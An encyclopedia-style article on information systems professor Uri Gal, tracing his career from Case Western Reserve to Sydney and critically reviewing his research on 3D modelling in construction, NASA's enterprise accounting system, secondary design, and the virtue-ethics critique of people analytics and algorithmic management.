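# Uri Gal: academic career, research and public commentary

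## From Case Western Reserve to a professorship in Sydney

Uri Gal is Professor of Business Information Systems at the University of Sydney Business School. According to the school's biography, *Uri Gal*, he studies the organisational and ethical aspects of digital technologies, and is particularly interested in how algorithms change the nature of work.

His field, information systems, is the study of how organisations and people build and adopt digital technology and how that technology changes them. If a supermarket replaces its paper roster with an app, a computer scientist might ask whether the app finds a workable roster quickly. An information systems researcher is more likely to ask whether staff still swap shifts among themselves, whether the shift manager has lost some discretion, and whether everyone phones each other to get around the app. Many academics in the field work in business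 schools, and they often draw on sociology and philosophy. At Sydney they belong to the School of Strategy, Innovation and Technology, which the university describes as combining business information systems with strategy, innovation and entrepreneurship.

### The doctorate in Cleveland

Gal took his PhD at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. Sydney's biography of him confirms the university but gives no year. Youngjin Yoo, an information systems scholar now at the London School of Economics (LSE), was on the Case Western Reserve faculty during Gal's time there. His CV, LSE's *Professor Youngjin Yoo* (2026), lists Gal's dissertation under 2007, with information systems as its subject.

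In that CV, Yoo lists the doctoral students whose dissertations he chaired or co-chaired separately from those for whom he was a committee member, one of the small panel of academics who advise an American doctoral candidate and examine the dissertation. Gal is on the committee list, so Yoo contributed to the supervision of his dissertation but did not lead it. Yoo's move to Temple University in Philadelphia in 2006 probably doesn't explain this, because he later co-chaired two other Case Western Reserve dissertations, both dated 2008.

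Neither Yoo's CV nor Sydney's biography says who chaired Gal's committee or gives the dissertation's title. Kalle Lyytinen and Richard Boland, both on the Case Western Reserve faculty, are about equally plausible candidates, but without a dissertation record neither should be listed as Gal's supervisor. Lyytinen, a Distinguished University Professor, works on digital innovations and how they shape organisations and industries, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Kalle Lyytinen*. This is close to Gal's early interests, and the two have written together several times. Boland studies how people make sense of ambiguous situations in organisations, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Richard Boland Jr*, and he co-wrote Gal's earliest listed paper. These joint papers don't establish who supervised Gal, because professors also write with students they do not supervise.

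The year 2007 for Gal's doctorate is better supported, although the document that gives it contains at least one mistake. In it, Yoo lists a 2008 journal article that he wrote with Gal under the title of a different paper, from 2005. The addresses on Gal's publications also support the 2007 date. He was still at Case Western Reserve when Berente, Gal and Yoo presented *Dressage and the illusion of management control* (2006) at a European conference, and he had a post in Denmark by the middle of 2008.

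### Working with Yoo and Lyytinen

Gal's publications begin in 2005, while he was a student. The first entry on his page in the computer science bibliography dblp is a conference paper from that year, written with Yoo and Boland, on the objects and infrastructures that different groups share and how these affect the groups' identities. Gal, Lyytinen and Yoo (2008) developed the idea more fully in a journal article, *The dynamics of IT boundary objects, information infrastructures, and organisational identities*, which examined the arrival of three-dimensional modelling in the building industry. Gal was the first author, and the other two contributed equally, according to a note to the article.

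The *European Journal of Information Systems* received the manuscript of that article on 6 September 2006, when Gal was very likely still in Cleveland, and published it on 24 June 2008, after he had left. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. In the acknowledgements, Gal and his co-authors thank Boland, Jessica Luo, Ryan Baxter and Nicholas Berente. Baxter and Berente also appear in Yoo's lists of Case Western Reserve doctoral students, with dates of 2007 and 2008, so they were near contemporaries of Gal in the programme.

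Yoo was already working on both of the topics Gal took up as a student. In April 2003 Yoo gave a talk on digital 3D representations in architecture and construction, and Gal's construction papers belong to this line of work. Yoo was also a research associate at NASA's Glenn Research Center in Cleveland in 2003 and 2004, and in 2004 he was lecturing on the agency's troubles with a new financial management system. This interest led to a journal article by Berente, Gal and Yoo (2010), *Dressage, control, and enterprise systems*, about an accounting system that NASA introduced in 2004. Gal's earliest choices of subject were therefore probably due partly to the group around him. This is not unusual, because the field relies on case studies and it is hard for a doctoral student to get access to a large organisation without the help of a professor who already has it.

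dblp lists four items that Gal wrote with Lyytinen. A 2007 conference paper, co-written with Jessica Luo Carlo and Gregory Rose, dealt with radical innovation in organisations. The construction article followed in 2008, as did a four-page panel paper on information systems and the service economy, with three further authors. The panel paper also appears in the listing for Gal kept by IFIP WG 8.2, an international working group of researchers on information systems and organisations.

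The fourth paper, *Identity Orientation, Social Exchange, and Information Technology Use in Interorganizational Collaborations* (Gal, Jensen and Lyytinen, 2014), came six years after the third and returned to the building industry and to a single metal fabrication company. By then Gal was in Sydney, Tina Blegind Jensen was in Copenhagen and Lyytinen was still in Cleveland. Gal and Lyytinen were therefore still collaborating at least seven years after Gal's student days, whatever formal role Lyytinen had in them.

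### Aarhus, and perhaps Copenhagen

Gal's first documented post after the doctorate was at the Aarhus School of Business, part of the University of Aarhus in Denmark. The 2008 construction article lists him in the school's Department of Business Studies. A second 2008 paper, Gal and Jensen's *Organisational Identity and the Appropriation of Information Systems*, gives both authors Aarhus addresses. Neither paper gives his job title or start date.

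Jensen was Gal's most lasting contact from his years in Denmark. She later moved to Copenhagen Business School, and the two wrote together again in 2014, 2017 and 2020. Their 2017 and 2020 work, written with Mari-Klara Stein, was about the use of data to manage employees.

Gal may have held a second Danish post, in Copenhagen, between his time in Aarhus and Sydney. Copenhagen Business School's public database of its researchers' activities has an entry, *Identity in Information Systems Research*, for a talk he gave on 8 June 2009 at a European conference in Verona. Universities normally log the talks of their own staff, so the entry suggests that he had some position in Copenhagen at the time, but it falls well short of proof. Annemette Kjærgaard, who co-authored the conference paper from that year on the same theme, did work at the school, and someone could have logged the talk because of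 her. Copenhagen Business School's *Annemette Kjærgaard* (2019) describes her as a specialist in organisational identity and organisational change.

He certainly worked with Stefan Henningsson and Niels Bjørn-Andersen of the school in Copenhagen. He joined them and Yao-Hua Tan, who was in the Netherlands, in a European project on customs and international trade. The group wanted to redesign the information systems behind cross-border trade so that customs authorities could rely on the internal controls of "trusted traders" and open fewer containers. It drew on work that Gal and his co-authors had done before he moved to another continent to define an information infrastructure as the shared systems, standards and working habits that people depend on to use information.

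### Sydney

The customs project also helps to date Gal's move to Australia. *The Next Generation Information Infrastructure for International Trade* (Henningsson, Gal and colleagues, 2011) lists a University of Sydney address for Gal (spelled "Sidney"). The article was submitted in June 2010, revised that November and published in April 2011. Gal's address could have been corrected at any of those stages, so it is safe to conclude only that the move came after the Aarhus papers of 2008 and no later than April 2011. If the Verona talk does reflect a job in Copenhagen, the move came between June 2009 and April 2011.

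He has been at Sydney since, possibly starting as an associate professor, the rank he held before becoming a professor. In Australia, professor is the highest academic rank, one step above associate professor, and not a general word for university teachers as it is in the United States.

Gal was promoted to professor sometime after he arrived at Sydney, but the date is unclear. The *Author Archive* of Government Executive, an American news site that has republished his writing, lists him once as professor and twice as associate professor, without dates. His University of Sydney biography gives only his current title.

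The University of Sydney Business School's *Academic staff* lists him under business information systems, along with several people he has published with: Raffaele Ciriello, Dirk Hovorka, Carol Hsu, Allen Lee, Na Liu and Kai Riemer. He also works as a paid speaker. *Prof Uri Gal*, a page from the speakers' bureau Saxton, advertises his keynotes on responsible AI, managing people with AI and oversight of AI agents. The page's description of him as an "international expert" is promotional, but its list of topics is decent evidence of what he now talks about to business audiences.

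### Co-authors and editorial work

Gal rarely publishes academic papers alone. His dblp list, which runs to April 2024, contains 14 journal articles (one listed twice), 23 conference papers and a book chapter, all with co-authors. The list doesn't include his writing for the general public.

Nicholas Berente is Gal's longest-standing co-author. They were students together and published six joint papers between 2006 and 2022. Sean Hansen joined them on two of these, a 2008 conference paper on how information systems research ranks and sorts people and its 2011 journal version. These were Gal's first publications on ethics, and they appeared before AI became fashionable. Hansen and Gal returned to the subject in 2022, with Allen Lee, in an article on how researchers should analyse the ethics of algorithmic decisions.

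Gal worked with other co-authors as his interests changed. With Matt Germonprez, he wrote about people who adapt software after its designers have finished it. With Friedrich Chasin and Riemer, he traced how ideas about technology change over time on Wikipedia. He and Barney Tan studied the Chinese appliance maker Haier in 2012 and later worked with Anna Zaitsev on how software teams coordinate. According to UNSW, another university in the city, Tan was a professor at Sydney before he moved to UNSW, and he is now a senior deputy dean of its business school. Gal and David Goad worked on privacy and internet-connected devices, including a 2021 experiment on people's choices.

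Gal is an associate editor of the *Information Systems Journal*, according to his Sydney biography, which gives no starting date. Associate editors typically handle individual submissions, choose the reviewers and advise a senior editor on whether to publish. The journal published his 2011 ethics article with Berente and Hansen. He also co-wrote the introduction to a special issue of the *European Journal of Information Systems*, a task that usually falls to the issue's guest editors. The introduction, *Who do you think you are?* (Whitley, Gal and Kjærgaard, 2014), reviews research on identity, in the sense of who a person or organisation takes itself to be, and on identification, in the sense of proving who someone is.

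### Citations, and which papers are his

The 2026 Rankless page *Uri Gal*, built on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists 42 papers and 754 indexed citations, counting only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. It also gives a larger total of about 1,200. His h-index there is 12, meaning that 12 of his papers have at least 12 citations each.

The 2020 article with Jensen and Stein on people analytics has 156 of the 754 citations, or about a fifth. Rankless lists only 20 of the 42 papers and omits both the 2008 construction article and the 2014 article with Lyytinen, so ranking his work by this list alone would be misleading.

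Gal's entries in automatic databases also contain a few authorship errors. Rankless lists Sean Hansen as "Susan". The IFIP listing gives seven authors for a 2018 paper on transparency in algorithmic decisions, but dblp lists only Goad and Gal. The other five edited the volume in which the paper appeared.

Rankless attributes to Gal two 2024 papers in education journals, one on a randomised trial in higher education run with the help of AI and a companion paper on experiments with an AI chatbot. Both are some distance from his usual subjects, but they are probably his. In 2021 and 2022 he had published with Ilker Cingillioglu and Artem Prokhorov on whether universities' activity on Twitter and Facebook affects which university students prefer, and an experiment in higher education research would be a natural next step. However, Rankless shortens the author lists to "Gal, Uri, et al.", and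 neither paper is in dblp's list, which stops in April 2024. The two papers together account for 11 of the 754 citations, so the total would change little without them.

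## Studies of technology and organisational change

Much of Gal's early research is about how changes in shared technology affect people who work together. His main case was the building industry, where some firms replaced flat drawings with three-dimensional computer models from the 1990s onwards. He wrote at least five papers about this with various colleagues.

### Three terms and a building model

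A boundary object is something that different groups share and that each uses in its own way. For example, an architect and a contractor might share a computer model of a museum. The architect uses it to check that a curved wall looks as intended, while the contractor uses it to work out how much steel to order and what has to go up first. Both can rely on the model without agreeing on what matters about it or knowing much about each other's trade. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer set out the idea in a 1989 study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley.

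To use the model, both firms need software that opens the file, a contract that settles whether the model or the paper drawing is binding, and surveyors who measure from the same point. All of this belongs to the information infrastructure.

Organisational identity is what a firm's members take to be its central and distinctive character. In Gal and Jensen's view, members keep remaking it through their dealings with customers, suppliers and competitors. A contractor whose staff think "we build what's on the drawing" has a different identity from one whose staff see themselves as partners in the design, even if both do the same construction work.

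### The versions of the study

*The Dynamics of Boundary Objects, Social Infastructures and Social Identities* (Gal, Yoo and Boland, 2005) presented a single case study of 3D modelling. Earlier research had treated boundary objects mainly as aids to translation between groups, but the paper suggested that groups also use them to form and express their identities.

*The Dynamics of Boundary Objects, Social Infrastructures and Social Identities* (Gal, Yoo and Boland, 2008), a working paper, makes the same argument with three vignettes drawn from interviews over three years. The online library that hosts the paper dates it to 2008, but other researchers cite it as a 2004 paper. The earlier date is more plausible, since fieldwork for the wider research project was already under way in 2002, and would make the working paper the first version rather than a late one.

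The 2008 journal article with Lyytinen and Yoo has two case studies and replaces "social infrastructures" with "information infrastructures" and "social identities" with "organisational identities". The new terms narrowed the claim from social groups in general to organisations that work together.

### How change spreads from firm to firm

*The dynamics of IT boundary objects, information infrastructures, and organisational identities* describes how a change in a shared object leads to changes in an organisation's information infrastructure and identity. If an architect starts sending a 3D model instead of 2D drawings, for example, a metalworking firm that wants to use it has to change its information infrastructure by buying software, training its designers and measuring differently. Its staff also take on new tasks and deal with different people, and their idea of what the firm is changes.

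The metalworking firm still exchanges models with its partners through routines that Gal and his co-authors call boundary practices. Its partners therefore start to receive different files and requests, which gives them a reason to change as well. Gal and his co-authors claim only that change in one firm creates the conditions for change in the firms it works with, which may not follow.

Gal and Jensen's paper from the same year and the same research project gives a detailed example. They studied A. Zahner, a metal fabrication firm in Kansas City, Missouri, that was founded in 1897 and had 220 employees at the time. Zahner learned about 3D design from the architect Frank Gehry. Gehry's firm had adopted CATIA, a program from the aircraft and car industries, to build a large fish sculpture for the 1992 Barcelona Olympics.

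On a conventional 2D job, the general contractor sent Zahner drawings, Zahner sent back drawings of the parts it planned to make, and the contractor checked them. Zahner dealt only with the trades whose parts touched its own, such as glass and structural steel, usually through the contractor. Each firm was liable only for its own work and had good reason not to get involved in other firms' work. Gal and Jensen describe Zahner's identity on these jobs as that of a "detached worker". The chief executive said in an interview that this way of working "shapes who we are and what we do".

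In 2003 Zahner joined the construction of the Hunter Museum of American Art in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The architect, Randall Stout, designed its warped surfaces in 3D but issued the contract documents in 2D. He also shared a 3D model, but it lacked detail and had no legal force, and the general contractor didn't have the skills to use it. Some of the steel ended up six inches out of place. Zahner was the only subcontractor with 3D skills and had built its own detailed model, so the general contractor and the other trades came to it for measurements. A project manager called the firm an "all-around fixer". Many of Zahner's staff were frustrated at having to do the general contractor's job.

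Zahner joined another Stout project in 2006, the Art Gallery of Alberta in Edmonton, and this time it pressed the architect and general contractor to choose firms that could work in 3D. Knowledge of 3D tools became a condition of bidding. Stout put a detailed master model into the contract, and the main firms all measured from the same zero point. They used different design programs and converted their files through a separate program. Zahner could go back to making metal parts, but it could now see much more of what the other firms were doing. One of its engineers estimated that the gallery was about four times as complicated as the Hunter Museum, and said the work went far more smoothly.

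The Zahner case fits the 2008 model quite well, since the firm changed and then pushed for change in the firms around it. But the software did little by itself. The same architect designed both buildings in Rhino. Edmonton differed in the contract, the detail in the model and the skills of the other firms, which matter because a 3D model isn't much use as a shared object if only one subcontractor can read it.

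### What a few cases can support

Two case studies can show that a sequence of events is possible and trace how one event led to the next, but not how often this happens. They also can't separate the effect of 3D modelling from other changes at the time, such as more experienced partners or a better contract. The Zahner cases are unusual for the industry too, because Gehry and Stout design buildings that 2D drawings can barely describe, and a firm that clads ordinary warehouses has much less reason to change.

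Identity is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Gal and Jensen inferred changes in Zahner's identity mainly from changes in its tasks, roles and dealings with other firms. If changes in work are the evidence for changes in identity, identity will appear to change whenever work does, and saying that one leads to the other doesn't mean much. The interviews contain some separate evidence, such as a project manager's remark that the firm had become more open to new ideas, but the account relies mostly on 16 interviews with six Zahner employees, out of 93 interviews at 16 organisations in the wider project. The last visit to Zahner was in 2007, so the staff were probably describing a gallery that was still under construction.

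Gal and Jensen acknowledge that they looked at events from one firm's point of view and did not examine power and conflict in depth. This gap matters because firms without 3D skills stood to lose work when Zahner pressed for partners who had them, and those firms might have described collaboration less favourably.

In a 2014 article with Lyytinen, Gal and Jensen revised the model to put more weight on "affordances", meaning what a technology allows particular users to do in a particular setting. They argue that new affordances make possible new kinds of exchange between firms, in which a firm can redefine itself. The revision improves the model because it helps explain why the same software had such different results in Chattanooga and Edmonton. However, the article isn't an independent test, since two of the original authors co-wrote it and it covers the same industry.

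In a 2010 article, Star complained that researchers using her concept concentrated on one of its three parts, the freedom of each group to interpret the object differently. She said they tended to neglect the work arrangements around the object and the movement between its loose shared form and its more specific local uses. She added that the concept isn't useful at every scale. The 2008 article, which Star had commented on in draft, avoids some of this criticism by making infrastructure central. Her point about scale is a stronger objection to the article's model, which ranges from a shared computer file to the identity of whole companies.

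Lee (2007) doubted that every object that groups share is a boundary object, and the half-readable 3D model at the Hunter Museum is a good example of the difficulty. Whyte and Lobo (2010) cite the 2008 article as part of a shift in research from local cooperation around printed drawings to digital coordination across several sites. They also point out that designers use shared objects to create something new, whereas a museum tries to preserve what already exists.

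Physical objects also remain relevant alongside digital models. *Innovative construction and the role of boundary objects* draws on ten months of observing project meetings and workshops for another Gehry building, and focuses on a full-size mock-up of part of the façade. None of this work tests whether change spreads from firm to firm as the 2008 model predicts. That would require following several neighbouring firms from before the new technology arrived and comparing them with firms whose partners stayed with 2D.

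### NASA's Full Cost initiative

Zahner chose its new technology. Gal, Berente and Yoo studied how NASA employees responded to a new system that management introduced across the whole agency.

The new system, Full Cost, was a form of activity-based accounting, which charges each activity for the costs it causes, including a share of common expenses such as buildings and support staff. It ran on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which handles finance, purchasing and other functions for an entire organisation. The foreword to Blanchard's *Performance Budgeting* (2006), a report on NASA and another federal agency, traces the US government's effort to link budgets to results back to 1947 and describes full cost information as central to better programmes and budget decisions.

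The conference paper that preceded the journal article describes an unnamed government research agency, almost certainly NASA. The agency had ten centres, each with its own financial system, and was introducing an ERP system whose second phase was called "full cost". Headquarters wanted to see what the centres were spending and make sure the money went to projects Congress had approved.

Berente, Gal and Yoo took the word "dressage" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it in his history of prisons and discipline. It normally means training a horse to make precise movements on command. They apply it to activity whose purpose is to demonstrate obedience rather than achieve a practical result, as when a horse trots on the spot in an arena.

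They distinguish two kinds of dressage at work. "Dressage-as-control" refers to the parts of a system that satisfy a demand for discipline without necessarily helping anyone to do the work. "Dressage-as-response" refers to employees reacting with visible compliance that adds nothing to the work, while doing the real job elsewhere. For example, an employee might fill in a form after the decision it is supposed to authorise has been made.

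The 2006 paper drew on interviews with 68 people at the agency, 29 at a large manufacturer and 12 in a division of another company. At the agency, informal arrangements among local managers made spending look closer to the budget than it was. In the smaller manufacturing business, engineers were supposed to wait for headquarters to approve a design change. If parts were already in production, they sometimes made the change on the spot and sent the paperwork afterwards. At the large manufacturer, all 13 salespeople who were asked about the official procedure for speeding up an order said they used it only for orders that weren't critical. For important orders, they used their personal contacts.

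These examples are convincing evidence that people work around enterprise systems while appearing to comply. Berente, Gal and Yoo used sites where they were already doing research and chose examples that illustrate Foucault's principles of discipline. This is a reasonable way to develop a concept, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

In the journal article, which is about NASA alone, Berente and colleagues conclude that one kind of dressage leads to the other, and that complete control through an enterprise system is impossible. In the earlier paper, they described a possible spiral in which managers demand more control for its own sake and employees respond by feigning more compliance. They also warned executives who use data from such systems to make strategy that the figures may partly reflect what employees thought the system required. This is probably the most useful idea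 in the two papers, and it is relevant to Gal's later work on managing workers by algorithm.

The argument is weakest in the phrase "for its own sake", because a budget form that a scientist sees as a pointless ritual may be useful to a member of Congress who wants to know where the money went. Berente, Gal and Yoo accept that enterprise systems often improve efficiency, and they say only that some elements of Full Cost were dressage, but deciding which elements depends on whose work counts as productive. They also say that demonstrative control is "inevitably" part of such systems in contemporary organisations, which a study of one agency cannot establish.

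Later research on the same system presents workarounds more favourably. In *Institutional Contradictions and Loose Coupling*, Berente and Yoo examine the months just after the system went live. They describe NASA as an organisation with several sets of values and assumptions, some of which conflicted with the managerial thinking behind the software. *Routines as Shock Absorbers During Organizational Transformation* (2016) followed purchasing and project management over a longer period. Researchers had generally assumed that a mismatch between software and working practice undermines control, but at NASA people's routines adjusted over time in ways that allowed a stable implementation. Activity that looks like evasion in the first year may therefore be part of how an organisation adapts to its software.

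### Users who redesign technology

At NASA, users had to adapt quietly to software that was meant to constrain them, but other systems depend on users to finish them. Wikipedia and Twitter, for example, would still work as software without articles or tweets, but they would have little value. In *Secondary Design*, Germonprez, Hovorka and Gal (2011) call what developers do before they release a system "primary design" and what users do to it afterwards "secondary design".

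Germonprez, Hovorka and Gal use the queue in a coffee shop as an everyday example. The owner can fix the queue in advance with ropes and signs, or leave some of it open and let customers settle it through comments and disapproving looks. They don't assume that the customers' version is the most efficient, and this separates their work from research on "lead users", which looks for customers whose inventions a company could sell.

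Secondary design can happen at the functional layer, where people combine tools or services in new ways, or at the content layer, where they change the information in a system and what it means to them. The three conclude from their case study that users' behaviour is partly planned and partly improvised. Users also move between taking part in a shared activity and turning its results into something fixed. In a related working paper, *Theorizing On Secondary Design*, they analyse the process as a series of actions that people perform through language.

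The 2011 article criticised design research in information systems for tending to stop at release. Its main difficulty is that its idea of design is too broad. If posting a tweet counts as designing Twitter, it is hard to think of any use of Twitter that isn't design. Later researchers made the idea more practical. *Principles for enabling deep secondary design* uses two cases to derive four principles for the original designers and four for the users who take over from them.

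### Software teams and technology lifecycles

In 2020 Gal published a paper with Anna Zaitsev and Barney Tan on coordination in agile software development, in which teams build a product in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. The paper extends his interest in coordination to teams that expect their requirements to change before the product is finished, whereas a construction firm can usually refer to a contract and a set of drawings.

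In *Technology Lifecycles and Digital Technologies*, Gal, Berente and Chasin (2022) asked whether the technology lifecycle model holds for digital technologies, some of which have hardly any physical form. The model is a standard account of how innovations develop, in which rival designs compete, one wins, and a long period of small improvements follows. Researchers developed it for physical products of the industrial age. Gal and colleagues looked at discourse, meaning what the various people with an interest in a technology say about it, because they think discourse helps to shape how digital technologies develop.

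They found that discussion follows a similar course for more and less material technologies in the first era of the lifecycle, then diverges in the two later eras. It also stays at a high level for longer when a technology is largely nonmaterial. A precursor to the article, *Patterns of Discourse for Digital Technologies in the Era of Incremental Change* (Gal, Berente and Chasin, 2015), compared devices, services and concepts. Discussion of devices settled fairly quickly, discussion of concepts never fully settled, and discussion of services fell between the two.

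This is a reason to doubt that every digital technology eventually reaches a stable form. But continued debate about a concept such as "the cloud" is imperfect evidence that the technology is still changing. People may also go on arguing because the term is vague and companies keep attaching it to new products.

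## The ethics of managing workers by algorithm

Most large companies keep records of their staff's calls, sales and emails. When managers search those records for patterns, such as which recruits tend to resign within a year, they are doing people analytics, the use of data and algorithms to hire, assess and manage workers. Xerox Services, for instance, gave its human resources managers a software-generated score for how well each applicant fitted a job.

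Gal has written about people analytics since 2017, mostly with Tina Blegind Jensen and Mari-Klara Stein. *Breaking the vicious cycle of algorithmic management* (Gal, Jensen and Stein, 2020) argues that managing workers by algorithm can keep them from developing good character. Critics more often complain of surveillance or biased results, which a company can address, at least in principle, by collecting less data or fixing the model. The character argument is harder to answer because it could apply even to a lawful system that makes accurate predictions.

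### The promise of people analytics

Gal and colleagues report that supporters of people analytics say it lets managers make objective, unbiased decisions from evidence and gives workers more chances to grow personally and professionally. For example, a manager who promotes his golf partners may overlook a good candidate in the warehouse, and software that searches everyone's record might find her. Huselid and Minbaeva (2018), in *Big Data and HRM*, add that large data sets can reveal hidden patterns and that companies already used such methods in places such as call centres. Software can process all of a call-centre employee's calls, while a supervisor might listen to five a month.

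People analytics often only advises managers, who can ignore it. Algorithmic management goes further by using software to do part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or judging performance. Uber's app, for example, matches drivers with passengers. Gal and colleagues think the growing use of people analytics is leading to an era of algorithmic management. That is plausible where busy managers approve whatever the software recommends, but less so where they check its recommendations.

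Gal, Jensen and Stein (2017), in *People Analytics in the Age of Big Data*, had already questioned the assumptions behind the supporters' case and proposed an agenda for research. They pointed out that managing people by algorithm raises ethical and practical problems that managing a supply chain does not. Giermindl, Strich and colleagues (2021), in *The dark sides of people analytics*, draw partly on that paper when they list three common assumptions: algorithms make better decisions than people, past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and a company can optimise self-aware human beings much as it optimises materials. The last is the most doubtful, because people, unlike materials, can change their behaviour when they know they are being scored.

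### Virtue ethics

In virtue ethics, philosophers ask which character traits make a good life and what lets people develop them. The approach goes back to Aristotle, who thought people acquire habits such as courage and generosity by practice. Honesty develops in the same way. A child tells the truth at first because her parents insist on it. After doing so many times, and seeing what happens when others lie, she may come to care about the truth for its own sake, and she is an honest person only once she does.

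Rules alone aren't enough, because no list of instructions covers every case. Frank criticism, for example, may help a colleague who has asked for it but hurt one who has just come back from a funeral. Virtue ethicists call the ability to see what a situation requires "practical wisdom". People develop it by making judgements, getting some of them wrong and finding out why. Someone who has good traits and can exercise them is on the way to flourishing, which means living well over a whole life rather than just feeling content.

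Jobs matter in this theory because adults spend much of their lives at work and get practice in whatever their work involves. A job that never calls for judgement can therefore harm a worker, even one who is well paid and enjoys it.

### Opacity, datafication and nudging

Gal and colleagues identify three ethical challenges in people analytics: algorithmic opacity, datafication and nudging. They argue that these challenges together form a vicious cycle and limit people's ability to develop virtues and flourish.

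Ruth answers calls for an insurance company. Software scores each call out of 100, and her average affects her shifts and her bonus. One afternoon a man rings to cancel his late wife's car insurance. He is confused by the forms and wants to talk, and Ruth stays on the line for 19 minutes. The call scores 54, compared with her usual score of about 80.

Ruth knows that something lowered her score to 54, but she doesn't know what. It could have been the length of the call, the silences, or her skipping the part of the script where she offers home insurance. Her supervisor can't tell her, because he sees only the same number on his own screen. This is algorithmic opacity, which means that the people an algorithm affects can't see how it reaches its results. If the supervisor had listened to the call and told her that she was kind but should have sent the forms first, she could have agreed or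 argued, and either way she would have thought about how to treat the next bereaved caller.

Datafication reduces people and their activity to data that a company can count and compare. Ruth's software measures duration, silence, tone and sales. It doesn't measure whether the widower hung up knowing what to do or whether he deserved the extra time, so her patience with him appears in the data only as a longer call that counts against her. At her monthly reviews, she and her supervisor discuss her averages, and after a while she starts to think of a good call as a short one.

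Her screen also has a bar that turns amber after six minutes, when a message suggests that she offer to end the call. She is free to ignore the message, which makes it a nudge, a way of steering people's choices through how options appear without forbidding any. But it comes up dozens of times a week, and she can't tell how much ignoring it will count against her, so she mostly goes along. Even when the prompt is right and the call should end, Ruth hasn't made the judgement herself.

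These problems can reinforce one another. Ruth can't see how the scoring works, so she follows the prompts to be safe. That makes her calls more alike and easier to reduce to a few numbers. The numbers then look like a fair summary of her work, so the company stops asking supervisors to listen to calls, and soon nobody can explain what a 54 means. Ruth might also start transferring difficult callers before the bar turns amber, much as NASA employees feigned compliance with their accounting system, and the company would then be training its software on behavior meant to evade it.

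### A fallible companion

Gal and colleagues want organisations to treat people analytics as a "fallible companion technology" rather than give it up. They also want organisations to create new roles and practices around it and to design the software on different principles.

In Ruth's company, the supervisor might treat a score of 54 as a judgment based on a great many calls but sometimes wrong. He would listen to the recording before drawing a conclusion, and Ruth could dispute the score. The company might employ someone to check the scores and explain them to staff. Its software could show which parts of a call lowered the score, let Ruth attach a note, and avoid interrupting her during the call.

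These changes would probably help Ruth, but they take time, and saving supervisors' time is one of the main reasons to buy such software. A company under pressure is likely to stop the listening but still use the word "companion".

### What the argument rests on

In the 2020 article, Gal and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure the effects of people analytics on anyone's character. Giermindl and colleagues describe the article as one of the few exceptions in a literature that pays more attention to helping firms perform than to ethical risks. They reviewed 66 papers, 53 of which discussed the opportunities of people analytics, and found little rigorous research on its consequences. Hüllmann and Mattern, in *Three Issues with the State of People and Workplace Analytics*, also report a lack of scientific evidence for the claimed benefits.

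Much depends on what the software replaces. The reasons of human supervisors can also be unclear, sometimes even to the supervisors, and a label like "bad attitude" describes a person about as crudely as a number does. If Ruth's previous supervisor gave the best shifts to his friends, she may learn more under the software. Gal and colleagues could reply that Ruth can at least ask a supervisor for his reasons and tell him when they are bad, which is a fair point if he listens.

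Their case against nudging also needs a limit. Aristotle thought people start to acquire virtues under someone else's guidance, and a prompt that reminded Ruth to check whether callers had understood her might make her more considerate, as a good trainer would. The test is whether she comes to understand the reason for the reminder and could do without it, and a prompt meant only to shorten calls fails that test.

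Some supporters of analytics want to build ethics into it. *The HR analytics cycle* criticises most definitions of the field for neglecting the ethical collection and use of staff data, and sets out a seven-step process that includes it. This is sensible but doesn't answer the objection, because Ruth's employer could collect her data with her full consent and still give her nothing to learn from.

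Evidence on opacity is mixed. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion group, with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Some received recommendations from an algorithm they could interpret and others from one they could not. Overall, employees were less averse to the algorithm they could not interpret. Workers evidently don't always resent opacity, but someone who accepts a recommendation without understanding it isn't getting much practice in judgement. The algorithm also advised them about stock, and people may feel differently about one that grades them.

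Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people follow algorithms partly because of social pressure, since an algorithm has a recognised standing at work. Earlier researchers had pointed to confidence in the machine or a wish to save effort. Liel and Zalmanson ran four studies using a set-up from research on conformity. If they are right, Ruth might follow a prompt that she knows to be wrong, and publishing the scoring formula would not be enough to stop her.

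Gal has also warned, according to HRM Online, that managers lose skill as they take less part in decisions. A supervisor in Ruth's company who no longer listens to calls might gradually lose the ability to tell a good call from a bad one.

People analytics can also damage trust between managers and staff. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports a study in which people judged managers as more unfair if they used people analytics to make an already unwelcome decision. The finding is about perceptions and offers little evidence about character, but it does suggest that using data won't automatically make a decision look objective to the person affected.

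Many employees don't yet work under anything as thorough as Ruth's system. Bottesch, Schwenke and colleagues (2025) see potential in the approach, but say in *Driving business value through people analytics* that it is not yet mature in many firms. In those firms, both the benefits and the harms are probably smaller than either side suggests.

### From transparency to refusal

Gal's earlier position was milder. In 2018 he and David Goad argued that many criticisms of algorithmic decisions have less to do with the technology than with a lack of transparency in its use. They considered the spread of algorithms unavoidable and wanted to make them more legitimate, meaning more acceptable under a society's norms and values.

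Goad and Gal divided transparency into three parts. "Validation" is how much humans review an algorithm's decisions, before or after they take effect. "Visibility" is how well people can see and understand how the algorithm reached a result. "Variability" is how much decisions differ with the data about each person. They suggested that Uber drivers would accept their performance targets more readily if they knew that human managers checked the gradings. But they recognized that users may trust a system less the better they understand it. The paper presents no original data and ends with seven propositions for other researchers to test.

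The paper includes a good example of how a prediction can make itself come true. A company ranks its new salespeople by expected performance and gives more training to those at the top, who then sell more. This makes the ranking look accurate, and the recruits at the bottom get no chance to prove it wrong.

Transparency would solve only part of Ruth's problem. Even if she could see the formula, she would still have the amber bar and a score that left out kindness. By 2020 Gal treated opacity as one of three problems, a real change of emphasis and, on the whole, an improvement.

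He has also helped companies to adopt the technology. *People Analytics*, a report he wrote with Riemer and colleagues, from the University of Sydney Business School and the consulting firm Capgemini, surveys the software on the market, sorts it into five types and advises readers on how to start a project. This is compatible with the 2020 article, which accepts people analytics in a modified form, but the report's aims of employee satisfaction, productivity and retention are quite different from Aristotle's.

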